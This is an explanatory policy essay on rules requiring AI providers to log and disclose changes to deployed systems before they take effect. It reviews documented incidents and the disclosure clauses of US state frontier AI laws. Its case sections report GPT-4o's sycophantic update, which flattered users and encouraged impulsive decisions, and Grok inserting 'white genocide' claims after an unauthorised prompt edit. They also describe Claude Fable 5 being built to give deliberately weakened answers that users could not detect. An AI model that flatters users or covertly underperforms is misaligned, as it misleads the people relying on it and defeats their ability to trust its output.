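# Disclosing changes to deployed AI systems before they take effect, and logging urgent exceptions

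## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what the rule controls

A disclose-before-effect rule requires the provider of an AI system already in use to record each change and tell named recipients, such as a regulator or the businesses that build on the system, before the change takes effect. AI laws so far mostly require disclosure at or before deployment and set no waiting period, so anyone drafting such a rule has little to copy.

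The case for a disclosure rule starts with how companies supply AI. People who use "a model" are using it together with a good deal of other software, running on the provider's computers. The provider can alter any of this without changing the product's name. A modification, or change, is any alteration, anywhere in the system, that can affect the system's behaviour.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes into three layers. The model layer is the trained model. The system layer is the instructions, filters, routing and tools around it. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the same model. They found that existing governance frameworks apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. A rule that defines a change as "a new model" would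 therefore miss many changes.

### The parts, and how fast each can change

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how it turns an input into an output. They are the slowest part of the system to change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers update ChatGPT by taking a base model, training it on examples of good answers, then applying reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. They test many small adjustments separately, merge them into one candidate, and evaluate it before release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name, which suggests months between updates, though the final switch took two days. Quantization can also change the weights without new training. It stores them at lower numerical precision, which makes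 the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers.

The system prompt is text that the provider puts before every conversation, and changing it requires no training. One Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI decided that an update had gone wrong and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the old weights, which took about 24 hours.

Default reasoning effort sets how long a model works on a problem before answering, for users who have not chosen a setting themselves. More thinking generally gives better output. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the default as a value that the product sends with each request. Changing it means changing one setting. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three adjustments to thinking times for a single ChatGPT model between 10 January and 4 February 2026, the last of which reversed an accidental reduction.

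Safety filters are separate classifiers that screen requests or answers and can block them. A new classifier must be trained, but a provider can change the score at which an existing one blocks as quickly as any other setting. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it, because hosts apply different filters. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks.

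Routing software sends each request to a particular model or group of servers. OpenAI has used it to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to particular models, and in October 2025 the company changed which model received some of them. OpenAI also moves paying users to a smaller model when they hit a usage limit. A user's route can change from one message to the next under an existing routing rule, without anyone editing anything. For the purposes of a disclosure rule, the modification is the edit to the routing rule.

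Tools are the things a model can call on, such as web search, a code runner or a store of documents. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 developers using its service for building agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) have been able to replace the tools in a running session, and some replacements take effect on the model's next call. The customer makes these changes, so a drafter has to decide whether the rule binds customers as well as providers.

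The last part that can change is the serving software and chips, which run the weights and pick each successive word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations, and that any infrastructure change needs checking on all three. The speed of fixes varies widely. OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in two models three days after releasing them, kept both models' names, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests. A routing fix that Anthropic deployed on 4 September 2025 did not fully reach Amazon's cloud until 18 September.

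A single waiting time for all these parts would slow changes to some much more than others. Two weeks is a modest addition to months of work on new weights, but it would make up nearly all of the time needed to release a prompt edit that takes an evening to write.

### Fixed versions and moving names

A snapshot is a frozen version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that points to whichever version is current. Providers offer both, and the name alone doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" names one fixed snapshot, although it has no date, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

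Providers often change the model behind an alias. OpenAI did so with its "chat-latest" alias on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" name for its Gemini models. This is already a small disclose-before-effect rule, but it is voluntary and covers only customers who chose a moving name.

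Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Chatbot users are in effect always using an alias that can be switched to a different snapshot.

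A deployed system's behavior can change even when its model identifier stays the same. Anthropic guarantees the weights and configuration behind an ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and word-selection software can still change, occasionally with small visible effects. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a given model) for more than four months. They compared the probabilities the models gave to possible first words of a reply and found 37 suspected changes. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new software or new chips. That distinction may not matter much to a customer whose application has just broken, and a disclosure rule tied to version numbers would cover only some of the causes.

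### When a change takes effect

Providers usually release a change in stages, giving it to a small share of users and monitoring the results before widening the rollout. Engineers call the first group a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on software operations, gives an example in which a faulty release makes 20% of requests fail but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. An A/B test uses the same tools to compare two versions, each given to a different group of users. Google treats canarying as a form of A/B testing.

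When a change is rolled out in stages, "before it takes effect" has no obvious meaning. OpenAI says it first gave its April 2025 GPT-4o update to a small number of users in an A/B test, then began the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. It dates the update to the 25th. If the law used that date, OpenAI could have given notice on Friday morning, when a large part of the public already had the new version, and still have complied. A provider could also stop a rollout at 95% and claim that the change had not yet taken effect.

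Under the safer definition, a change takes effect when it first reaches any user outside testing, however small the share of traffic. A rule can reasonably treat people who volunteer for a trial version as testers, because they know what they have signed up for. Ordinary users whom a provider assigns to the new version in an A/B test have not agreed to it, so for them the change has taken effect.

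This definition has drawbacks. Providers run A/B tests to find out whether a change is worth releasing, so they would have to disclose some changes that they later drop, and users who know about an experiment may react differently to it. Staged rollouts also protect people, and a rule that made them burdensome could push providers towards releasing to everyone at once. One way to reduce the burden is to accept a single disclosure before the first stage that lists the later ones. Another is to choose carefully which kind of disclosure has to come first.

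### Recording, notifying, publishing and approving

"Disclosure" can refer to several duties that differ in how burdensome they are and what they achieve. Recording means keeping an internal record of what changed, when, and who authorised it. Notifying means telling particular people, such as a regulator or business customers. Publishing means making the information available to anyone. Approval differs from all of these because someone must consent to the change and can refuse. Under prior notice, the provider may proceed even if the recipients object.

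Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises tenants, and wants to rewrite its system prompt so that the bot stops quoting legal limits on deposits. At 9.40 on a Tuesday, an engineer enters the old text, the new text and the reason in a log that nobody can edit undetected. The change takes effect at 10.00, when the new prompt goes to 5% of users. Under the rule, the company has until Wednesday at 10.00 to email the regulator and the housing charities that use the bot, and until Friday to add a line to its public release notes. A reviewer then has thirty days to decide whether the new text may stay. In this example, only the recording came before the change took effect. A full disclose-before-effect rule would also require the company to send the emails before 10.00 on Tuesday, but could leave the timing of the publication and the review unchanged.

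Existing proposals and standards combine these duties differently. *Statement 35*, part of a standard for Australian government agencies, requires phased rollouts and change management that includes notifying stakeholders. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that when a public agency's model changes significantly, the agency should update a file on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. It does not call for the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments, on the ground that full process for every minor adjustment would freeze the use of AI.

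### What prior disclosure is for

Advocates of prior disclosure want it for several reasons, and the reasons do not all call for the same rule.

The most obvious reason for advance disclosure is that users can prepare. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe how people who work with an AI system learn over time when to trust it and where it tends to go wrong. An update may make that knowledge outdated. With warning, a hospital or a bank can rerun its tests and retrain its staff. But the warning has to be usable. Ferrario and Hatherley note that a clinician may have access to update documentation but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care.

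Prior disclosure also lets outsiders object while the provider can still hold the change back. Under a notice-only rule, the value of this depends on what other powers the recipients have, or on how much the provider cares about complaints. Providers sometimes respond to complaints, as Anthropic did when it reversed a reduction in default reasoning effort after users objected, but by then the lower setting had been in effect for nearly five weeks.

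A record of changes also helps people trace why a system's behavior changed. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a hypothetical public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, an alias may now point to a different version, a safety policy or a tool may have changed, or the agency's own test may be faulty. Without a record, nobody can tell which. Providers have the same problem with their own systems. During a series of faults in 2025, engineers at Anthropic could see complaints rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular recent changes. Tracing requires an accurate record with exact times, but not advance notice.

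The rule's remaining purpose is deterrence. Chauvin and colleagues list changes a provider might make quietly, such as serving quantized versions to save money or switching to lighter models at busy hours. A company that must log each change beforehand must either record such a practice or break the rule. This deters the company only if someone might notice the breach, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they examined gave outsiders a way to verify that the system being served was the one described in its published safety evaluations.

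So preparation and objection are the only reasons to require a notice period longer than zero. A drafter who cares mainly about tracing and deterrence can require the log entry first and allow the change a minute later.

That matters because fixes and rollbacks are also modifications, so any waiting time delays them too. If a three-day notice period with no exceptions had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, the prompt text that it pushed late on Sunday would have reached users late on Wednesday, and the rollback that began on Monday would have begun on Thursday. The rule would also have delayed the faulty update by three days, and perhaps someone would have spotted the problem in that time. But OpenAI's own evaluations had mostly looked good, and a short notice describing a subtle improvement would have given outsiders little information.

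Experience with ordinary software does not settle which effect is larger. Google reports that new code or configuration triggers most of its incidents, which favours slowing changes down. Its engineers also find that frequent releases bring fixes to users sooner, and that small releases are easier to reverse. A provider facing a waiting period may be tempted to save up its changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace to any one of them. Ferrario and Hatherley argue against disclosing every change, because that would overwhelm users with detail, and against disclosing none, because users would be relying on a system they no longer understand. They also reject halting updates, because the system would no longer fit the conditions it operates in. A workable rule has to identify the changes that should wait, and let urgent repairs go ahead without letting every other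 change skip the wait.

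## What undisclosed or poorly disclosed changes have done

The best-documented cases come from three companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies' own accounts, which they usually wrote after users complained. The dates in those accounts are probably right, but outsiders can't easily check the explanations. The sample is also skewed, because a harmful change that nobody noticed would have left no account.

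The dates below come from OpenAI and Anthropic and, for the Grok edit, from xAI's statement as VentureBeat quoted it.

| Change | Part changed | First reached users | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Weights | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 |
| Grok edit | System prompt | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May 2025 |
| Claude misrouting | Routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September 2025 |
| Claude corrupted output | Serving software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
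| Claude word-selection fault | Serving software | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code lower effort | Default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | Software around the model | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code brevity instruction | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 hidden limits | Safeguards | 9 June 2026 | About 11 June 2026 |

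Anthropic needed a month to find the misrouting and start fixing it. It knew about the lower effort setting from the start, and the only delay was in deciding that the setting was a mistake. Disclosure has a different effect when the provider can't find a fault than when it has made a bad decision.

### Deliberate changes that the provider misjudged

OpenAI's update of April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the adjustments together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a reward based on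 their ratings can push a model towards agreeing with them.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so the company went ahead. It expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Staff recognised the problem after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals. The repair took less than 72 hours from the first prompt patch to the end of the rollback.

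A rule requiring disclosure before changes take effect would plainly have applied to this update. A short notice describing a subtle improvement would have prevented nothing, but if the rule had required OpenAI to list the new reward and the testers' doubts, outside researchers might well have predicted the effect of training on thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI has since promised to explain known limitations when it announces even small updates. That would not have helped much here, because the company hadn't yet recognised the limitation that mattered.

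Anthropic made a similar misjudgment in April 2026 when it added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, because a new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

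Publishing that instruction in advance would have let customers try it on their own work, but they probably would not have found a 3% drop in a few days, since Anthropic had missed it in weeks of testing. The text would have helped them more after the change took effect, when programmers who found the tool worse could have compared its behaviour with the new limits.

The lower default for reasoning effort is awkward for advocates of disclosure because Anthropic disclosed it. At the high setting, Claude Code occasionally thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. In tests, Anthropic found that the medium setting was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in an in-product dialog box. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic then added startup notices and a more visible control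 for changing the setting, but most users stayed on medium.

The dialog seems to have appeared when the change took effect, so Anthropic might have broken a strict rule requiring disclosure beforehand. But a few days' warning would hardly have altered the outcome. Users had an explanation and an easy way to switch back, which is more than most notices offer, and most of them still got the default. Notice of a changed default mainly protects people who read it and act on it. The harm ended only when Anthropic reversed its decision, which no notice rule could have required.

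### Faults that nobody intended

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed what happens when a user returns to an idle Claude Code session. The tool normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Processing all of this again after a long break is slow and expensive, so Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour.

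Because of a bug, the software kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued the task without most of that reasoning, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The system also had to reprocess text that it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

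No notice could have warned users about this effect, because nobody at Anthropic knew of it. An honest notice would have described idle sessions resuming faster and more cheaply. It might still have saved time later. A programmer who had read on 26 March that Claude Code would now discard some old reasoning would have had an obvious reason to suspect that change when the tool kept forgetting things the following week. Better review seems a more promising way to prevent such a fault. When Anthropic later gave its own models the faulty code and the code around it, Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not.

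The three Claude Code changes were also hard to tell apart because each affected a different group of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use of the tool or its internal tests. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, and Anthropic published its explanation nine days later. By then several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and security professionals had warned that the tool's code might be dangerously poor (Fortune, 2026).

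A dated public list of all three changes would have helped these users. For instance, they could have set the effort back to high and seen whether the forgetfulness remained. If it did, they could have ruled out the effort change, the only one Anthropic had explained, and looked for another.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in the summer of 2025, when three faults in its serving systems overlapped. From 5 August, one of them sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the software that spreads requests across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server,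 so some users were affected much more than average.

Meanwhile, a faulty configuration on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so English speakers sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. Engineers introduced another fault while fixing a precision problem. They rewrote the code that picks each word and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had been masking a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips. With the workaround gone, the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

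Fixes can therefore cause new harm, which is a reason to log them as carefully as any other change. If Anthropic had given notice of this rewrite, it would have described an improvement in precision, which is what the engineers intended.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its public status page that it had identified the causes (incident report *Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began.

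It is unclear whether a disclosure rule would have covered the load-balancing change. Anthropic holds its servers to strict standards of equivalence, so moving requests between them should not change the answers. An engineer asked on 28 August would probably have said, in good faith, that the change could not affect behaviour. A rule that exempted changes with no expected effect would have exempted this one, which spread the misrouting to many more users. But if providers had to notify a regulator every time they rebalanced their servers, the regulator would get so many notices that it would soon stop reading them.

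As a compromise, a rule could require providers to log such changes without notifying anyone. Complaints jumped on the same day as the load-balancing change, and a dated log entry would have made that easy to see. But Anthropic presumably had some internal record of what it deployed that day and did not immediately connect the two, so a log speeds up diagnosis only if someone compares it with the complaints.

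### An edit that bypassed the existing procedure

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so out of place. By 15 May xAI had investigated and reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

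xAI said that the edit had violated its policies and circumvented its code review for prompt changes. It promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on changes. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

A rule requiring disclosure before changes take effect would have covered this edit but probably would have made no difference. Someone who ignores a company's review procedure is unlikely to notify a regulator. The rule could have prevented the harm only if the software had blocked any prompt without a log entry. Disclosure also could not have sped up the diagnosis much, since xAI traced the edit in about a day. A log entry naming the person who authorised the change would have helped with accountability, but that same person would have had to create it unless the system did so automatically.

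xAI's record suggests that a written procedure alone is weak protection. The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for a Grok incident in February 2025, as The Decoder (2025) noted. After another incident, American lawmakers wrote to the company in July, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had actually put in place.

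### Limits that the provider hid on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that restricted what it would do in several fields. When a request touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity or biology, the system passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. When a request was about building frontier language models, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, that the safeguards for these requests would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

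The methods Anthropic listed included altering the user's prompt, adding signals to steer the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning only a small part of the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A researcher at one of those organisations could receive a deliberately weakened answer with no way of knowing.

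Critics found the paragraph within hours, although it was buried in a 319-page document. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and safety specialists who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access appalling. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.

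Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that an invisible safeguard could be built faster. Users can probe a safeguard that they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic accepted that it had made the wrong trade-off, and warned that making the safeguard visible might bring more false alarms. Its chat applications now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks them by default and gives the developer a reason.

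A rule about changes to deployed systems fits this case badly. Fable 5 was a new model, so a drafter might not count the safeguards it launched with as a modification. Even if the rule applied, Anthropic could argue that it had complied by publishing the system card. Each weakened answer came from a safeguard already in place, so there was no further change to trigger another notice. Users needed a label on each affected answer, and a drafter would have to add that as a separate duty.

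Yet disclosure also worked best in this case, because Anthropic knew what it intended to do to these users and described it accurately. Outsiders had something specific to object to, and they won within two days. OpenAI in 2025 could not have disclosed an effect it had failed to recognise, and neither could the engineers who wrote the caching bug. If Anthropic had published the system card a week before the release, the argument could have taken place before anyone received a weakened answer. But the same waiting period, applied to the repair, would have kept the hidden limits in place for another week.

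Anthropic has since replaced the original wording. An 11 June entry in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records that the company updated both the safeguards and their description. Readers who want the exact earlier text have to rely on bloggers' copies. Such editing is ordinary for a company document, but a log kept for investigators would also need to preserve the old entry.

### Claims in court

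Subscribers have sued Anthropic over the decline in Claude's service in the spring of 2026, alleging that it wrongfully degraded its paid Pro and Max plans between 4 March and 6 May. The consolidated case is *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, in California federal court, according to *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026). Anthropic was still defending the case in mid-November 2026.

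Anthropic has admitted the three Claude Code problems and given their dates, but the claims that it acted wrongfully and owes its customers money are allegations. Panin, who runs a company that builds AI computing hardware, goes further and writes that the degradation was intentional. According to Anthropic, the caching bug was an accident. The effort change is less clear-cut, because Anthropic knew from its own tests that the change traded a little quality for speed, but thought most users would benefit.

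The plaintiffs' period begins on the day of the effort change and ends more than two weeks after Anthropic fixed the last of the three problems. The extra time probably reflects complaints about usage limits. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, described a suit filed in July as "yet another" over those limits. A complaint by Isabelo Pascual, summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), covers both the problems and the limits. Pascual alleges that from 26 March subscribers used up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times on weekdays. A tighter limit reduces how much people can use a service without changing its answers, so a rule about changes in behaviour usually wouldn't cover it, though many customers may not care about the distinction.

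In a separate case about advertising, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith sued Anthropic over its promise that Max plans give five or twenty times more usage than Pro (NDTV, *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*). The multiples apply to each five-hour session, not to the weekly cap. On 6 November 2026 Judge Alex Tse let several claims proceed but rejected the argument that Anthropic had dealt unfairly with customers by changing limits during a billing period. Anthropic's terms allow such changes, according to Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026). If other terms are equally broad, customers who want notice of changes will have trouble getting it through contract law and will need a rule that requires it.

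Tse was less receptive to Anthropic's argument that a help page explained how the multiples worked. The page was two links away from the main sales pages, and customers could subscribe without seeing it. The ruling came at an early stage and concerns what a buyer would reasonably understand, so it sets no standard for notices of technical changes. Drafters could still infer from it that a court may give little weight to a disclosure that the people affected are unlikely to find.

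### Measuring drift under an unchanged name

These cases came to light because many people complained at once. Researchers have also tried to measure how a model's behaviour changes while its name stays the same. In the best-known attempt, in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave identical prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the figures Panin quotes, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of code that ran without editing fell from 52.0% to 10.0%. When asked to extract an answer in a set form, the model followed the instructions 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June.

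Critics accepted that GPT-4 had changed but disputed that it had become less able. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that are not prime. The 51.1% comes from that balanced test and is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. The fall in working code occurred because the June model wrapped its code in extra formatting, and programs that expected bare code could not run it.

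This criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 got worse more than it weakens the case for disclosure. If OpenAI knew about the formatting difference, one line of notice would have been enough for a business to prepare.

Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner found in 2024 that 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model they tested lost accuracy after an API update. About 70% of those losses exceeded five percentage points. Panin also reports that some predictions that had been right became wrong even when overall accuracy rose. A provider could therefore truthfully describe an update as an improvement even though it broke the one task a customer depended on, and only the customer's own tests would reveal the problem.

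The models in both studies are long out of date, and more recent evidence is of a different kind. The hourly tests by Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, were designed to detect changes, not to measure whether the answers improved. Safeguards also make newer systems harder to measure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks, slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Testers who switched the safeguards off would be measuring a model that the public can't use, but a score obtained with them on may hold only until Anthropic next adjusts the classifiers. An evaluator who repeats the test a month later and gets a different result therefore needs to know whether the classifiers changed in between.

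## What frontier AI laws require before a change

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for roughly the same group. All four require developers to disclose some changes to models already in use. They are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they are poorly suited to the faults that annoyed users of ChatGPT and Claude. But anyone drafting a stricter rule will probably start from their wording.

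### One sentence in three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the act requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," releasing any new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

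The word "concurrently" means that no advance notice is required. A developer complies if it publishes the report at the same moment it releases the modified model, but not if it publishes the report the next morning. Customers get no time to test the change before it takes effect, and outsiders get no chance to object.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now works the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's sentence on modified models word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General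 Business Law Section 1421*.

Illinois has copied the sentence too. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The sentence appears in the pre-signature text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same timing in the signed law. It is less clear when the duty begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to date it from 1 January 2028. In the bill, that date applies to the published safety framework and the first audit, but the clause on modified models has no date of its own, so it may apply sooner. The starting date matters little to companies that already report in California.

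All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so a change takes effect when the first outside user gets it. But the laws exclude making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it. Legislators presumably had outside testers in mind. A developer could argue that an A/B test on ordinary users is also primarily an evaluation, and so run a modified model on unwitting users for weeks before it had to report the change. Drafters can close this gap by limiting the exclusion to tests on people who have agreed to take part.

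It is also unclear how far the laws apply beyond a model's weights. They define an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which sounds broad enough to include a system prompt or a filter. But their definition of "deploy" mentions combining a model with other software, which suggests that the surrounding software is separate from the model. The only modifications the laws describe are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to an earlier model, and these appear in the rule for counting computing power.

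The more natural reading is therefore that retraining can count as modifying a model but editing its prompt can't. If so, none of the three laws would cover the Grok edit of May 2025 or the three Claude Code changes. A provider could even loosen a safety filter that its risk assessment relied on without having to publish a new transparency report, though it might then breach its own safety framework.

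### What the report contains and who receives it

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A developer can put all this in a system card.

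The list does not include a description of what changed. A developer could retrain a model, reissue the old report with a new release date and new risk results, and comply without explaining how the new version differs from the old one. A business whose prompts have stopped working needs that explanation. The Illinois bill requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which would help outsiders compare two versions, but only on catastrophic risk.

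Developers must publish the report, but they don't have to send it to a regulator. New York and Illinois separately require large developers to file a "disclosure statement" with a state agency, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not changes to models.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois bill has the same limits. Both penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but faces no fine under them if it doesn't. Neither measure lets customers sue over a violation, so people like the Claude subscribers now in court would still have to rely on contract and consumer law.

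Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 show how little the laws might add. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic released the model, and the system card that described the limits could serve as the transparency report. When Anthropic later made the limits visible, it changed the safeguards but, as far as outsiders know, not the weights, so it probably didn't have to publish a new report.

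### Developers write their own test

None of the three laws defines a substantial modification. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes the omission in Illinois, and California's list of definitions also leaves it out. The laws instead require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. New York requires this description to be "in detail", but California does not.

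There is a reasonable case for leaving the test to developers. They know their models best, and a number fixed by statute, such as a percentage of extra training, would soon be out of date. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. But this lets the company with the most to lose from a disclosure decide whether it has to make one. The laws don't tie "substantially" to catastrophic risk, so a change that made a chatbot much more flattering could in principle qualify. Companies will probably define the word in terms of catastrophic risk, though, because they write their tests into documents about that risk.

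OpenAI (2026) announced its current framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices align with new legal requirements. It is the company's official framework under SB 53, but it contains no test for a substantial modification. OpenAI does say it will update a model's risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for considering the model's risks acceptable, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. OpenAI treats this risk report as the same thing as California's transparency report, so it could argue that the passage supplies that test. But the passage applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and its language comes from the EU code.

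Anthropic has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The announcement of the framework lists the risks it covers, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and mentions tiers for judging a model's capabilities, but does not explain when a modification becomes substantial. The announcement also proposes a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". Like the state laws, the proposal does not define the term. It also does not mention when the update would be due.

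According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google has no separate compliance framework and relies on this general safety policy. The commentary describes version 3.1 as clearer than earlier versions about when and how Google reassesses the capabilities of new model versions. That is useful, but a company might retest ten versions and decide that only one needs a new report, so a rule for retesting doesn't fully determine when the public is told.

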